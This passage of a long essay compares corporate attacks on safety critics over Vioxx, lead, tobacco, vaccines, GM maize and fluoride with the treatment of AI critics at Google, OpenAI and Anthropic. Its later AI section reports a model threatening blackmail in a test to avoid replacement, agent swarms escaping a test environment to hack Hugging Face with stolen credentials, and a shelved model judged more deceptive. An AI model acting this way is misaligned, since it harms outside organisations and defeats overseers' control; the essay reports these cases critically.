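- Without Vioxx, between 7.9 and 12.4 of every 1,000 such patients would have had a heart attack each year.

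The number of extra cases is the years of use multiplied by the background rate and by the relative risk minus one. The published range is consistent with prescriptions of about 25 days each, for a total of 7.3 million years of use, including nearly 1.3 million at the high dose. At the lower background rate, that gives about 47,600 extra cases at the standard dose and 40,600 at the high dose, a total of 88,200.

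The high dose accounts for almost half of the total because of the factor of 5, which comes from VIGOR and is too high if naproxen protected the heart even a little. Graham and colleagues' own study of patients in California found smaller risks, and so did a British study of Vioxx, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. Changing only the relative risks in the calculation changes the answer a great deal:

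| Relative risk assumed | Where it comes from | Extra US cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for high dose, 2 for standard | Merck's trials | 88,000–138,000 |
| 3 for high dose, 1.23 for standard | California patients, compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers | 31,000–49,000 |
| 1.18 for all doses | British patients, compared with past users of Vioxx | 10,000–16,000 |

The last row is especially rough, because the British researchers counted a broader set of cardiovascular events. In the California study, the increase at the standard dose could also have been due to chance.

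Another dispute is about how soon the danger began. When Merck withdrew the drug, it told pharmacists that the results suggested an increased risk after 18 months of continuous use. If short-term users were safe, an estimate that counts every prescription equally is much too high. Graham and colleagues argue that the trial was too small to detect an early difference. In their own study, patients who had a heart attack or died suddenly while taking Vioxx had been on it for an average of less than four months.

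The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Graham's superior at the FDA disputed his figures at the Senate hearing. Estimates of deaths vary even more. Graham told the senators that 30 to 40 per cent of the people affected had probably died, which would mean at least 26,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks but only about 10,000 deaths. Part of the difference may be that Graham included people who died suddenly outside hospital.

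Whichever total is closest, most of the harm probably came after VIGOR. Americans filled 4.6 million Vioxx prescriptions in 1999, according to the Pink Sheet's *COX-2 inhibitors top 20 mil. scripts*. Pharmacy Times' *Top 200 Drugs of 2000* reports an increase of 323 per cent the next year, to about 19.5 million. So nearly 83 million of the 106.7 million prescriptions, or 77 per cent, were filled in 2001 or later, after the trial was published. If the doses and the patients stayed much the same, those prescriptions account for 77 per cent of Graham's higher range, or 68,000 to 108,000 cases. Merck received the trial's results in March 2000, and over 90 per cent of the prescriptions were filled after that month.

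From 2001 until the withdrawal, pharmacies dispensed about 1.8 million prescriptions a month. Each month of delay therefore meant about 550 extra cases on Graham's lower estimate, and between 1,500 and 2,400 on his higher one. Earlier withdrawal would not have prevented all of them, because many patients would have switched to other painkillers, some of which also raise the risk of heart attacks. Most of the older painkillers also cause more stomach bleeding than Vioxx did.

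### Why the delay had several causes

Merck's attacks on its critics account for only part of the delay, and nobody has measured how much. The calls to universities stopped in early 2001, when doctors could already read the VIGOR results. The attacks probably mattered most in 2000, when they kept some doctors from hearing Singh's questions at lectures.

Merck had much more powerful ways to sell Vioxx. Waxman cites a $300 million consumer advertising campaign and more than 3,000 sales representatives, and notes that sales soared after VIGOR. The FDA was also slow. The label did not mention VIGOR's heart findings until April 2002, and Graham testified that the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who had warned about Vioxx in 2001, blamed both the company and the agency in *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

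Graham's opponents were his managers at the FDA, not Merck. He said that in the summer of 2004 they pressed him to soften his conclusions about the high dose of Vioxx, and that one of them called his study "a scientific rumor". He feared for his job and consulted a whistle-blower group, according to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*. KFF Health News reported that Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre, replied that the exchanges were peer review and "a totally normal process". Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days after a meeting at which, by Graham's account, none of the managers saw a safety problem with the drug.

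People also disagree about when the evidence became strong enough. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) combined the trials in the order they appeared and concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. By the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had about 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients in the comparison groups. In the British records, though, the extra risk became statistically significant only in the drug's third year on the market. The Australian trial judge put the date at September 2004. A cautious regulator could reasonably have waited for more data in 2001, but Merck could have started a trial to measure heart risk instead of learning about it from a study of bowel growths.

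### What undid the campaigns

The campaigns failed most of all because others confirmed the scientists' findings. By 2005 the pooled data on lead included hundreds of children whom Needleman had never tested. Merck's own placebo-controlled trial provided the decisive confirmation of the warnings about Vioxx, and the company could hardly call that trial biased against the drug.

The companies' internal documents became public too late to do much to protect the scientists they described. The tobacco companies' files came out after the fight over Glantz's grant, and Merck's emails about doctors appeared in court in 2005, after Vioxx had left the market. The documents were useful in later cases, such as the racketeering trial, where the government could quote what executives had written to each other.

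Support from employers and colleagues made more difference to the scientists' careers than to whether their findings held up. Influential colleagues supported Glantz and Singh. Fischer's research on Joe Camel also held up, but his college would not help him, and he left. Research quality had little to do with the difference between Glantz's career and Fischer's.

### The campaigns that may have worked

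The known cases may overrepresent campaigns that eventually failed, because most of them came to light through lawsuits. People sue when they believe that a product has hurt them. If a campaign completely suppresses a finding, nobody confirms the danger, and the people harmed by the product don't know that they have anyone to sue.

Suppose companies run 100 campaigns, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail. Lawsuits expose half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes. Historians would then know of 20 failures and 3 successes, and might conclude that 87 per cent of campaigns fail, when the true figure is 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real number of hidden successes could be small, but nobody can work it out from famous cases, even a large number of them.

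Some of the campaigns' successes are publicly known, usually because a journalist or politician took an interest. Deborah Rice lost her place on the EPA's panel, and a sponsor withdrew from the Nairobi conference. In both cases the company or trade group got what it asked for, regardless of what later happened to the science.

To find more of these campaigns, researchers could start with studies that stopped instead of companies that lost. They could list the product safety projects that ended early at a group of universities and ask to see what companies had written to the deans. Some of the letters would probably be fair complaints about bad studies. Years later, a sound finding that a company suppressed can look the same as a mistaken one that it rightly challenged, because nobody cites either paper any more.

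## Is an attacked scientist more likely to be right?

A company has a reason to attack any finding that threatens its sales, whether the finding is true or false. An attack helps show whether a scientist is right only if companies attack true and false findings at different rates. The famous cases can make an attack look like a sign that the scientist is right, because Needleman, Glantz and Singh all had powerful opponents and their main findings held up.

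Suppose scientists publish 100 findings that some product is dangerous, and 60 of them are true. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Companies attack the scientists behind 30 of the 60 true findings (50 per cent) and 16 of the 40 false ones (40 per cent). Of the 46 findings that led to attacks, 30 are true, so hearing of an attack raises the probability that the finding is true only slightly, from 60 per cent to about 65 per cent.

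Now suppose the companies have private data showing which findings are false. They can answer most of the false findings by publishing the data, so they attack the scientist in only 20 per cent of these cases, or 8 of 40. Of the 38 findings that now draw an attack, 30 are true, so the probability that an attacked scientist is right is about 79 per cent.

The difference comes from the ratio of the attack rate for true findings to the rate for false ones. Before any attack, the odds that a finding is true are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An attack multiplies those odds by 50/40 in the first case, giving 1.875, and by 50/20 in the second, giving 3.75. If companies attacked every unwelcome finding, the ratio would be 1, and even a vicious attack would leave an outsider's odds at 1.5.

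The ratio can also fall below 1. Careless scientists make more mistakes for an opponent to find, and a company may prefer an easy target.

| Share of true findings attacked | Share of false findings attacked | Chance that an attacked finding is true | Chance that an unattacked finding is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 65% | 56% |
| 50% | 20% | 79% | 48% |
| 50% | 70% | 52% | 71% |

Nobody has measured the real rates. The second row applies only if a company knows the truth and doesn't attack when it has a good answer. Companies often don't know the truth. Merck's research chief blamed Vioxx for the heart attacks in VIGOR, then changed his mind within months. A phone call to a dean also takes so little effort that a company might make one whether or not it has a good answer. An internal email in which a company's own scientists accept a finding is much better evidence that the finding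 is right than an attack on the person who published it.

Outsiders also tend to hear about attacks from the people attacked. A scientist whose results have failed has more reason to talk about being attacked than one who can point to confirmation from other laboratories.

### Wakefield and Séralini

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders, and suggested a possible link to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The journalist Brian Deer later revealed that Wakefield had been working for a lawyer who was preparing to sue vaccine makers, for fees of more than £400,000. In 2010 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, ruled that Wakefield had acted dishonestly and struck him off, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper. Deer compared the paper with the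 children's records and reported in the *BMJ* that it had misrepresented all 12 cases. Wakefield denied fraud and said his opponents wanted to suppress research into vaccine safety.

Vaccine makers had a motive to discredit Andrew Wakefield, but that could not make his case histories accurate. Readers had relied on his word for those histories, so his honesty and his fees were relevant. The best evidence against a link between the MMR vaccine and autism doesn't depend on his character. In 2019 Danish researchers reported on 657,461 children and found that those who had received the vaccine were no more likely to develop autism than those who had not.

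The case of Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen in France, is more complicated because he had some good reasons to complain. In 2012 he and his colleagues published a two-year study of 200 rats. Some ate NK603, a maize that Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup, and some drank water containing Roundup. The researchers reported liver and kidney damage, more mammary tumours in females and earlier deaths. In November 2013 the editor of *Food and Chemical Toxicology*, Wallace Hayes, retracted the paper. He had found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive because the groups were small and the strain of rat was unsuitable.

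Séralini, Mesnage and colleagues (2014), in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, reply that the journal's editors knew the number and strain of the rats when they accepted the paper, and that inconclusiveness is not a recognised ground for retraction. They add that the journal appointed a former Monsanto employee as an editor after he wrote to complain about the study. Company documents released in American lawsuits in 2017 showed that Hayes had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto in 2012. Hayes said that he was not under contract at the time of the retraction and that Monsanto played no part in it.

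So Séralini had grounds to suspect Monsanto's influence, and the retraction may have been unfair, but the study was too small to support its conclusions about tumours. Each group had ten males and ten females, and rats of this strain often develop tumours in old age even when untreated. If half of untreated females develop them, two groups of ten on identical diets would differ by three or more affected rats about a quarter of the time. Séralini's team had nine treated groups and only one control group, so some large differences were likely even if the maize and Roundup were harmless. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) later found no harm from the same maize in another strain of rat, but did not repeat the experiment with Roundup in drinking water.

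### Enstrom and second-hand smoke

James Enstrom says his critics attacked him instead of his data. In 2003 he and Geoffrey Kabat published a *BMJ* study of Californians who had joined an American Cancer Society project in 1959. The study included about 35,600 people who had never smoked and whose spouses' smoking habits were on record. Those married to smokers were not significantly more likely to die of heart disease or lung cancer.

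The paper disclosed its tobacco funding in a statement of more than 200 words, where Enstrom wrote that he took the money because he could not get equivalent funds elsewhere. The American Cancer Society condemned the paper as a "Tobacco Industry Study" and quoted from his old correspondence with tobacco companies. Enstrom complains that the society and Glantz prepared their responses when only a shortened version of the paper was available. The *BMJ*'s website received more than 150 responses, mostly hostile, and by Enstrom's count only about 3 per cent referred to the paper's data.

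Some of this was unfair to him. His old letters didn't show that the analysis was wrong, and critics should read a whole paper before condemning it. But his count of responses is a poor measure of whether anyone answered the study, because a critic can identify a flaw in a study's method without citing its results. The cancer society did so when it said that smoke was so common in 1959 that almost everyone breathed it, including people whose spouses did not smoke.

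Enstrom answered with a 1999 survey in which 61.7 per cent of women who had never smoked, and whose husbands had never smoked, reported no regular exposure to other people's smoke. That contradicts the claim that almost everyone was exposed, but about 38 per cent of the comparison group may still have breathed smoke regularly. If second-hand smoke raises the risk of death by 25 per cent, and those women breathed as much of it as smokers' wives did, the study would show an increase of only 14 per cent. The difference would shrink further because many husbands who smoked in 1959 must have quit or died long before the study ended in 1998.

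Enstrom faced both personal attacks and a serious scientific objection, which he answered only in part. His study belongs in the evidence on second-hand smoke, but it can't outweigh the many others that found harm.

Phillips (2007), in *Warning*, defended Enstrom and argued that activists used the funding as a pretext. Phillips cited Michael Siegel, an anti-smoking researcher who took no industry money but whom other campaigners shunned after he corrected their exaggerated claims. Phillips disclosed that the smokeless tobacco industry paid for part of his own research. If he is right about the activists, people with no product to sell can also run discrediting campaigns. But the activists' behavior is not evidence of how much smoke the women in Enstrom's comparison group breathed.

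### Attacks on both sides over fluoride

Many American towns add fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay, usually at 0.7 milligrams per litre. The National Toxicology Program's *NTP monograph on the state of the science concerning fluoride exposure* (2024), a US government review, found with moderate confidence that children exposed to more fluoride, such as in water with more than 1.5 milligrams per litre, tend to have lower IQs. Scientists disagree about the effects of lower exposures, and the monograph called for more studies of them.

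Scientists on both sides of that disagreement have faced accusations about their integrity. Christine Till, a neuropsychologist at York University in Canada, led a 2019 study in which women who reported taking in more fluoride during pregnancy had children with IQs about three points lower. Popular Science's *The long battle over fluoride comes to a head* reports that in 2021 a group of academics and dental leaders accused her team of misconduct in complaints of more than 40 pages. One complaint asked York to fire her. The group said the team's statistics amounted to deliberate falsification but offered no direct evidence. Every institution that received a complaint dismissed it.

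In 2025 Till received an award named after Needleman. York University's *Christine Till awarded the 2025 Needleman Award Medal* quotes the citation, which praises her for "demonstrating integrity" when her finding came under attack. The award is for how she behaved and doesn't make the finding any more likely to be true.

On the other side, a 2020 review by mostly German scientists found no convincing evidence that fluoride harms brain development at the levels Europeans usually encounter. In *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, Neurath (2025) presents the review as the latest product of a long industry campaign. He says one senior author, Gerhard Eisenbrand, failed to disclose a leading role in a research organisation funded by Coca-Cola and other food companies. He also writes that the tobacco industry "seems to have" rewarded another,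 Jan Hengstler, and Hengstler's mentor with more than $500,000 in research funding.

In *Between evidence and allegation*, a reply both men co-authored, Buettner, Diel and colleagues (2026) call the tobacco allegation "demonstrably false" and say that Hengstler's group has only ever received public money. An accusation like Neurath's needs a document showing which of the two men received the funds, and "seems to have" is not enough. But the reply is wrong to say that Neurath did not engage with the review's scientific arguments. He objected, for instance, that the reviewers faulted studies for failing to control for other influences on IQ, while favouring a New Zealand study that controlled for fewer of them. The reply's main text doesn't discuss Eisenbrand's role and leaves the detailed answers to a supplement.

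Being attacked is not a reliable sign of being right, since Till and the German reviewers were both attacked and their conclusions about ordinary exposures conflict. Only better data can settle the question, and the newer results are mixed. *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,317 people who left high school in Wisconsin in 1957 and found no link between fluoridated water and lower IQ, but it estimated exposure from where people lived because nobody had measured how much fluoride each person consumed. HealthDay's *Study Raises New Questions About Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy* describes research on more than 2,500 American children that found lower scores on one kind of thinking test among those with higher exposure before birth.

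### How an outsider can judge a critic

Someone who can't evaluate the science can still check whether a critic addresses the data. In *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ*, Taylor, Eftim and colleagues (2025) answered twelve objections to their own analysis of 74 studies without discussing anyone's motives, and they gave numbers that a reader who disagrees can check. For example, when critics said that weak studies had distorted the result, they replied that the link with lower IQ remained when they analysed only the high-quality studies. When critics said that the studies differed too much from each other, they replied that 19 of the 22 high-quality studies found an association in the same direction. They also reported that their estimate for exposure before birth was not statistically significant, which did not help their case.

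Both the critic and the scientist should also disclose who pays them. According to Séralini and colleagues, Monsanto employees declared no conflicts of interest in the first online version of their criticism. *Advocacy Science* points out that Séralini chaired the scientific board of CRIIGEN, a French group critical of genetically modified crops. The New Lede (2025) reports that Neurath's employer campaigns to remove fluoride from drinking water. A critic who doesn't disclose such ties can still be right, as Monsanto's defenders were about the small groups of rats.

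A critic may also hold unwelcome results to a stricter standard than welcome ones. Séralini's team noted that Monsanto's 90-day safety study of NK603 had analysed blood from only ten rats of each sex per group, the same number as in their own study. They argued that if ten rats were too few to show harm, they were also too few to show safety. This argument is fair for the blood tests but less so for tumours, which are much rarer in young rats. At most, it weakens Monsanto's study without strengthening Séralini's.

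It also matters whether the author gets a chance to answer. The *BMJ* posted the attacks on Enstrom and printed a reply from him and Kabat, but turned down a longer one. The biotechnologist Paul Christou published a harsh article about Séralini's study in a journal he edited, and Séralini's team say nobody invited them to respond. A private letter to an employer usually gives the scientist no chance to answer. That can be justified when there is evidence of fabrication, because the institution may need to secure the records before the accused scientist hears of the complaint.

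Finally, a critic should be able to name a result that would change the verdict. Enstrom pointed out that the American Cancer Society could survey older Americans about the smoke they had breathed. If many reported little exposure, the society would have to give up its claim that almost everyone had been exposed. Till's dispute was harder to resolve. The managers of the Canadian data refused access to her critics, saying the critics had not shown enough expertise. Till and a collaborator had supported an outside review, but only by people without "ideological biases", a condition that could rule out almost any critic. Juliet Guichon, who drafted the complaints, then questioned whether the managers were independent of Till's team, but she offered no concrete evidence that they were not.

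The same test applies to the scientist under attack. A scientist who blames every failed replication on the company's influence leaves no way to show that the original finding was wrong.

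## How have people who raise alarms about AI been treated so far?

Needleman and Singh worked at universities, so anyone who wanted to pressure them had to go through a dean or head of department. Many of the best-informed critics of AI work for the companies they criticise, which can dismiss them, attach conditions to their shares or decide which papers they may publish. A company may have ordinary reasons for doing any of these things.

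Since 2020, AI companies and their allies have responded to warnings by attacking critics personally, attacking their motives or funding, applying legal pressure, and addressing the evidence. Firings are harder to classify because the employer and the employee usually disagree about the reason.

### Google and the paper on language models

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru and several colleagues, including University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. They warned that training these models used a lot of energy and that the models picked up prejudices from their training text. In November a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

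Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if she wasn't told, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed colleagues to criticise how Google treated women and minority staff. In early December, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before their deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it "ignored too much relevant research", including work on making models more efficient. He had a point about energy. The paper repeated other researchers' estimate that developing one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021 Dean and his colleagues calculated that this was 88 times too high, which would put the true figure at about 3 tonnes. But the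 error didn't affect what the paper said about prejudice in the training text, and Google could have published its own calculation without asking anyone to withdraw the paper.

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one paper. A review for quality alone would not need that instruction. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust that Gebru's departure had caused, though not for the decision. In February 2021 the company fired Mitchell, who had searched her work email for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. Google said she had taken confidential files out of the company. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out the next month with Gebru's name on it.

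### A director's paper and OpenAI's exit agreements

In October 2023 Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and OpenAI board member, co-wrote a paper on how AI companies show that they take safety seriously. It compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Toner. According to *The New Yorker*, he then approached other directors one at a time about replacing her, and some later felt that he had misrepresented their views to each other. A person familiar with Altman's side told the magazine that he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board.

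A chief executive can reasonably object when one of his directors praises a competitor in print. But Altman, like Merck's Louis Sherwood, complained to people with power over the author, and replacing Toner would not have shown that her comparison was wrong. The board dismissed Altman that November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

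In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. This stake in the company made up much of their pay and could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

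Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. *Vox* then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity and had Altman's signature on them. Executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove he was lying. OpenAI removed the clause and told most former employees that they were free to criticise the company.

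These agreements could keep evidence from reaching the public, though they didn't discredit anyone. An outsider can't tell a former employee who has nothing to report from one who has signed a secret agreement. Nobody knows how many people stayed silent because of the agreements, or what they would have said.

OpenAI fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. He later said he had annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about the company's weak protection against foreign spies. By his account, the official reason for his firing was that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had checked it for sensitive details first. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

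### Subpoenas to nonprofit groups

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI over its plan to move from nonprofit control to a more conventional business structure. Several nonprofit groups also opposed the plan. In 2025, OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena at least seven of them, by NBC News's count.

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to the group's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at home one evening in August. Calvin wrote in October that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also asked for documents about a California bill, which Encode was then supporting, that would make large AI developers publish their safety plans. Calvin accused the company of using the Musk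 lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, so the company wanted to know who funded the group and whether it was working with him. That was a fair question for a defendant to ask. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode. OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, who ran the watchdog group The Midas Project and had taken no part in the lawsuit. Johnston wrote that he would have replied "man I wish" if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk paid him.

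The demand for messages about a state bill is harder to justify, since the bill had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. R.J. Reynolds had a similar problem in Georgia, where the court found that Fischer's study of Joe Camel was irrelevant to a claim about missing health warnings. No judge appears to have ruled on the demand to Encode. Calvin said his group formally objected to handing over the messages and that OpenAI never replied. He also said a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's handling of discovery in the Musk case more generally.

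The subpoenas caused harm even without a ruling. Johnston said the publicity made it almost impossible for his group to buy insurance against lawsuits. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that what the company was doing "doesn't seem great", and acknowledged he might be risking his career by saying so.

### "Doomers" and their donors

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, wrote in a 2023 essay that professional AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". In August 2025, his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that started with more than $100 million. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The group's supporters often describe advocates of regulation as doomers, or as a network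 funded by a few rich donors.

The claim about donors is partly true. A foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz provides a large share of the money for AI safety groups, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Voters should know who funds these groups and who funds Leading the Future, but neither side's funding shows whether an AI system is dangerous.

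The fund's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring AI developers to have safety plans. An allied committee ran advertisements about his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that worked for the US immigration agency. Bores says he left because of that work. One of the fund's backers, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir, which makes it hard to believe the job was the real objection. Leading the Future also made an argument about the bill itself, that different rules in every state would slow American companies down.

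Bores was a candidate for Congress rather than a scientist reporting a finding, and politicians expect such attacks. Still, his case is the clearest example in AI of wealthy opponents attacking someone's personal history because of a dispute over safety rules.

### The companies' own bad news

AI companies have also published a lot of evidence against their own products. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that in a fictional test the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Merck, by contrast, taught its sales staff to dodge questions about VIGOR.

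The disclosures in the summer of 2026 were more serious because they concerned real victims. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Anthropic responded by searching more than 141,000 of its own test runs for similar behaviour and, Fortune (2026) reported, found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organisations. In September Anthropic announced a fourth (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

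OpenAI may have had little choice but to disclose the break-in, since Hugging Face could have announced it. Anthropic deserves more credit because it went looking for its own cases. Some people distrust even these disclosures. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that sceptics see AI companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. That could be true of vague statements about the future, but it is less plausible for a report that a company's model broke into someone else's computers, because such a report invites lawsuits and regulation.

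OpenAI also brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Companies that want to hide a problem don't usually let outsiders investigate it and publish their findings, though METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

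### Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon anticipated the usual objection and said that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview for Axios, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI and could in theory gain if customers moved there from Anthropic, but this motive is unlikely because he accused both companies in the same post.

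Neither company had commented when the Associated Press reported the resignation, but Anthropic's senior staff soon did. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Chief executive Dario Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

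Anthropic's managers publicly agreed with Coxon and apparently did not try to damage Coxon's reputation. Nothing in the cases of lead, tobacco or Vioxx resembles this response. Merck's Scolnick agreed with Vioxx's critics for a while, but only in private.

Agreeing with Coxon was also fairly easy, because he had not accused Anthropic of any specific act. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. A manager can accept a warning like that without recalling a product or correcting a published claim. Anthropic's response to an employee who reported that it had falsified a particular test would better show how the company treats critics.

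### A shelved model, three firings and a second resignation

OpenAI's conduct in the following weeks is harder to sum up. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Holding back a finished model costs money and helps competitors, so the decision is stronger evidence of caution than a statement would be. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

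On 1 October, three days after the report about the shelved model, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and Aschenbrenner had said something similar two years earlier. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead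 of the company's short-term interests. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking freely.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say which information the researchers had mishandled.

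Either account could be true. An employee can share too much with an evaluator while doing a legitimate job, and a company that works with METR still has secrets to protect. But OpenAI publicly questioned three people's trustworthiness without giving outsiders any way to check the charge. An independent reviewer could settle much of the dispute by reading the messages to METR and the policy, and by finding out whether OpenAI had tolerated similar messages from employees who didn't post about safety.

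David Robinson's resignation became public two days after OpenAI confirmed the firings. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for the kind of rigour that nuclear plants use. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), its source, the news site TechCrunch, reported no connection between his resignation and the firings.

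Robinson mainly argued that OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It didn't attack Robinson, but it also didn't address his argument, since repairing safeguards after every failure is the method he described.

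Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a better response to Robinson's criticism, because OpenAI acted before the public could be harmed, but it addressed only part of that criticism. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and withholding a model from release can't prevent damage done during testing.

### Anthropic and Cathedral

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security startup, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through other suppliers' software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Chowdhary (2026) writes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic authorises outsiders to look for weaknesses and report them.

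Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. It also said the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). An investigator with the access logs could check these specific claims, so most of the reply addressed the evidence.

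Anthropic also criticised Cathedral's conduct, saying that the startup had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security and had not disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. If Cathedral did leave out some of its testing, Anthropic had a right to complain, because a company needs to know everything a tester tried before it can work out what was exposed. But the weakness was real whether or not Cathedral's report was complete.

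Cathedral sells security, so it stood to gain from a dramatic story. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that investors valued it at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies were paying for its services. Its founders had worked for the government cost-cutting office that Musk once led, and Musk's xAI competes with Anthropic. An opponent could have used the Musk connection to discredit Cathedral. Futurism's headline opened with that connection, while Anthropic's published statements were about the break-in and the testing.

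### The charge of regulatory capture

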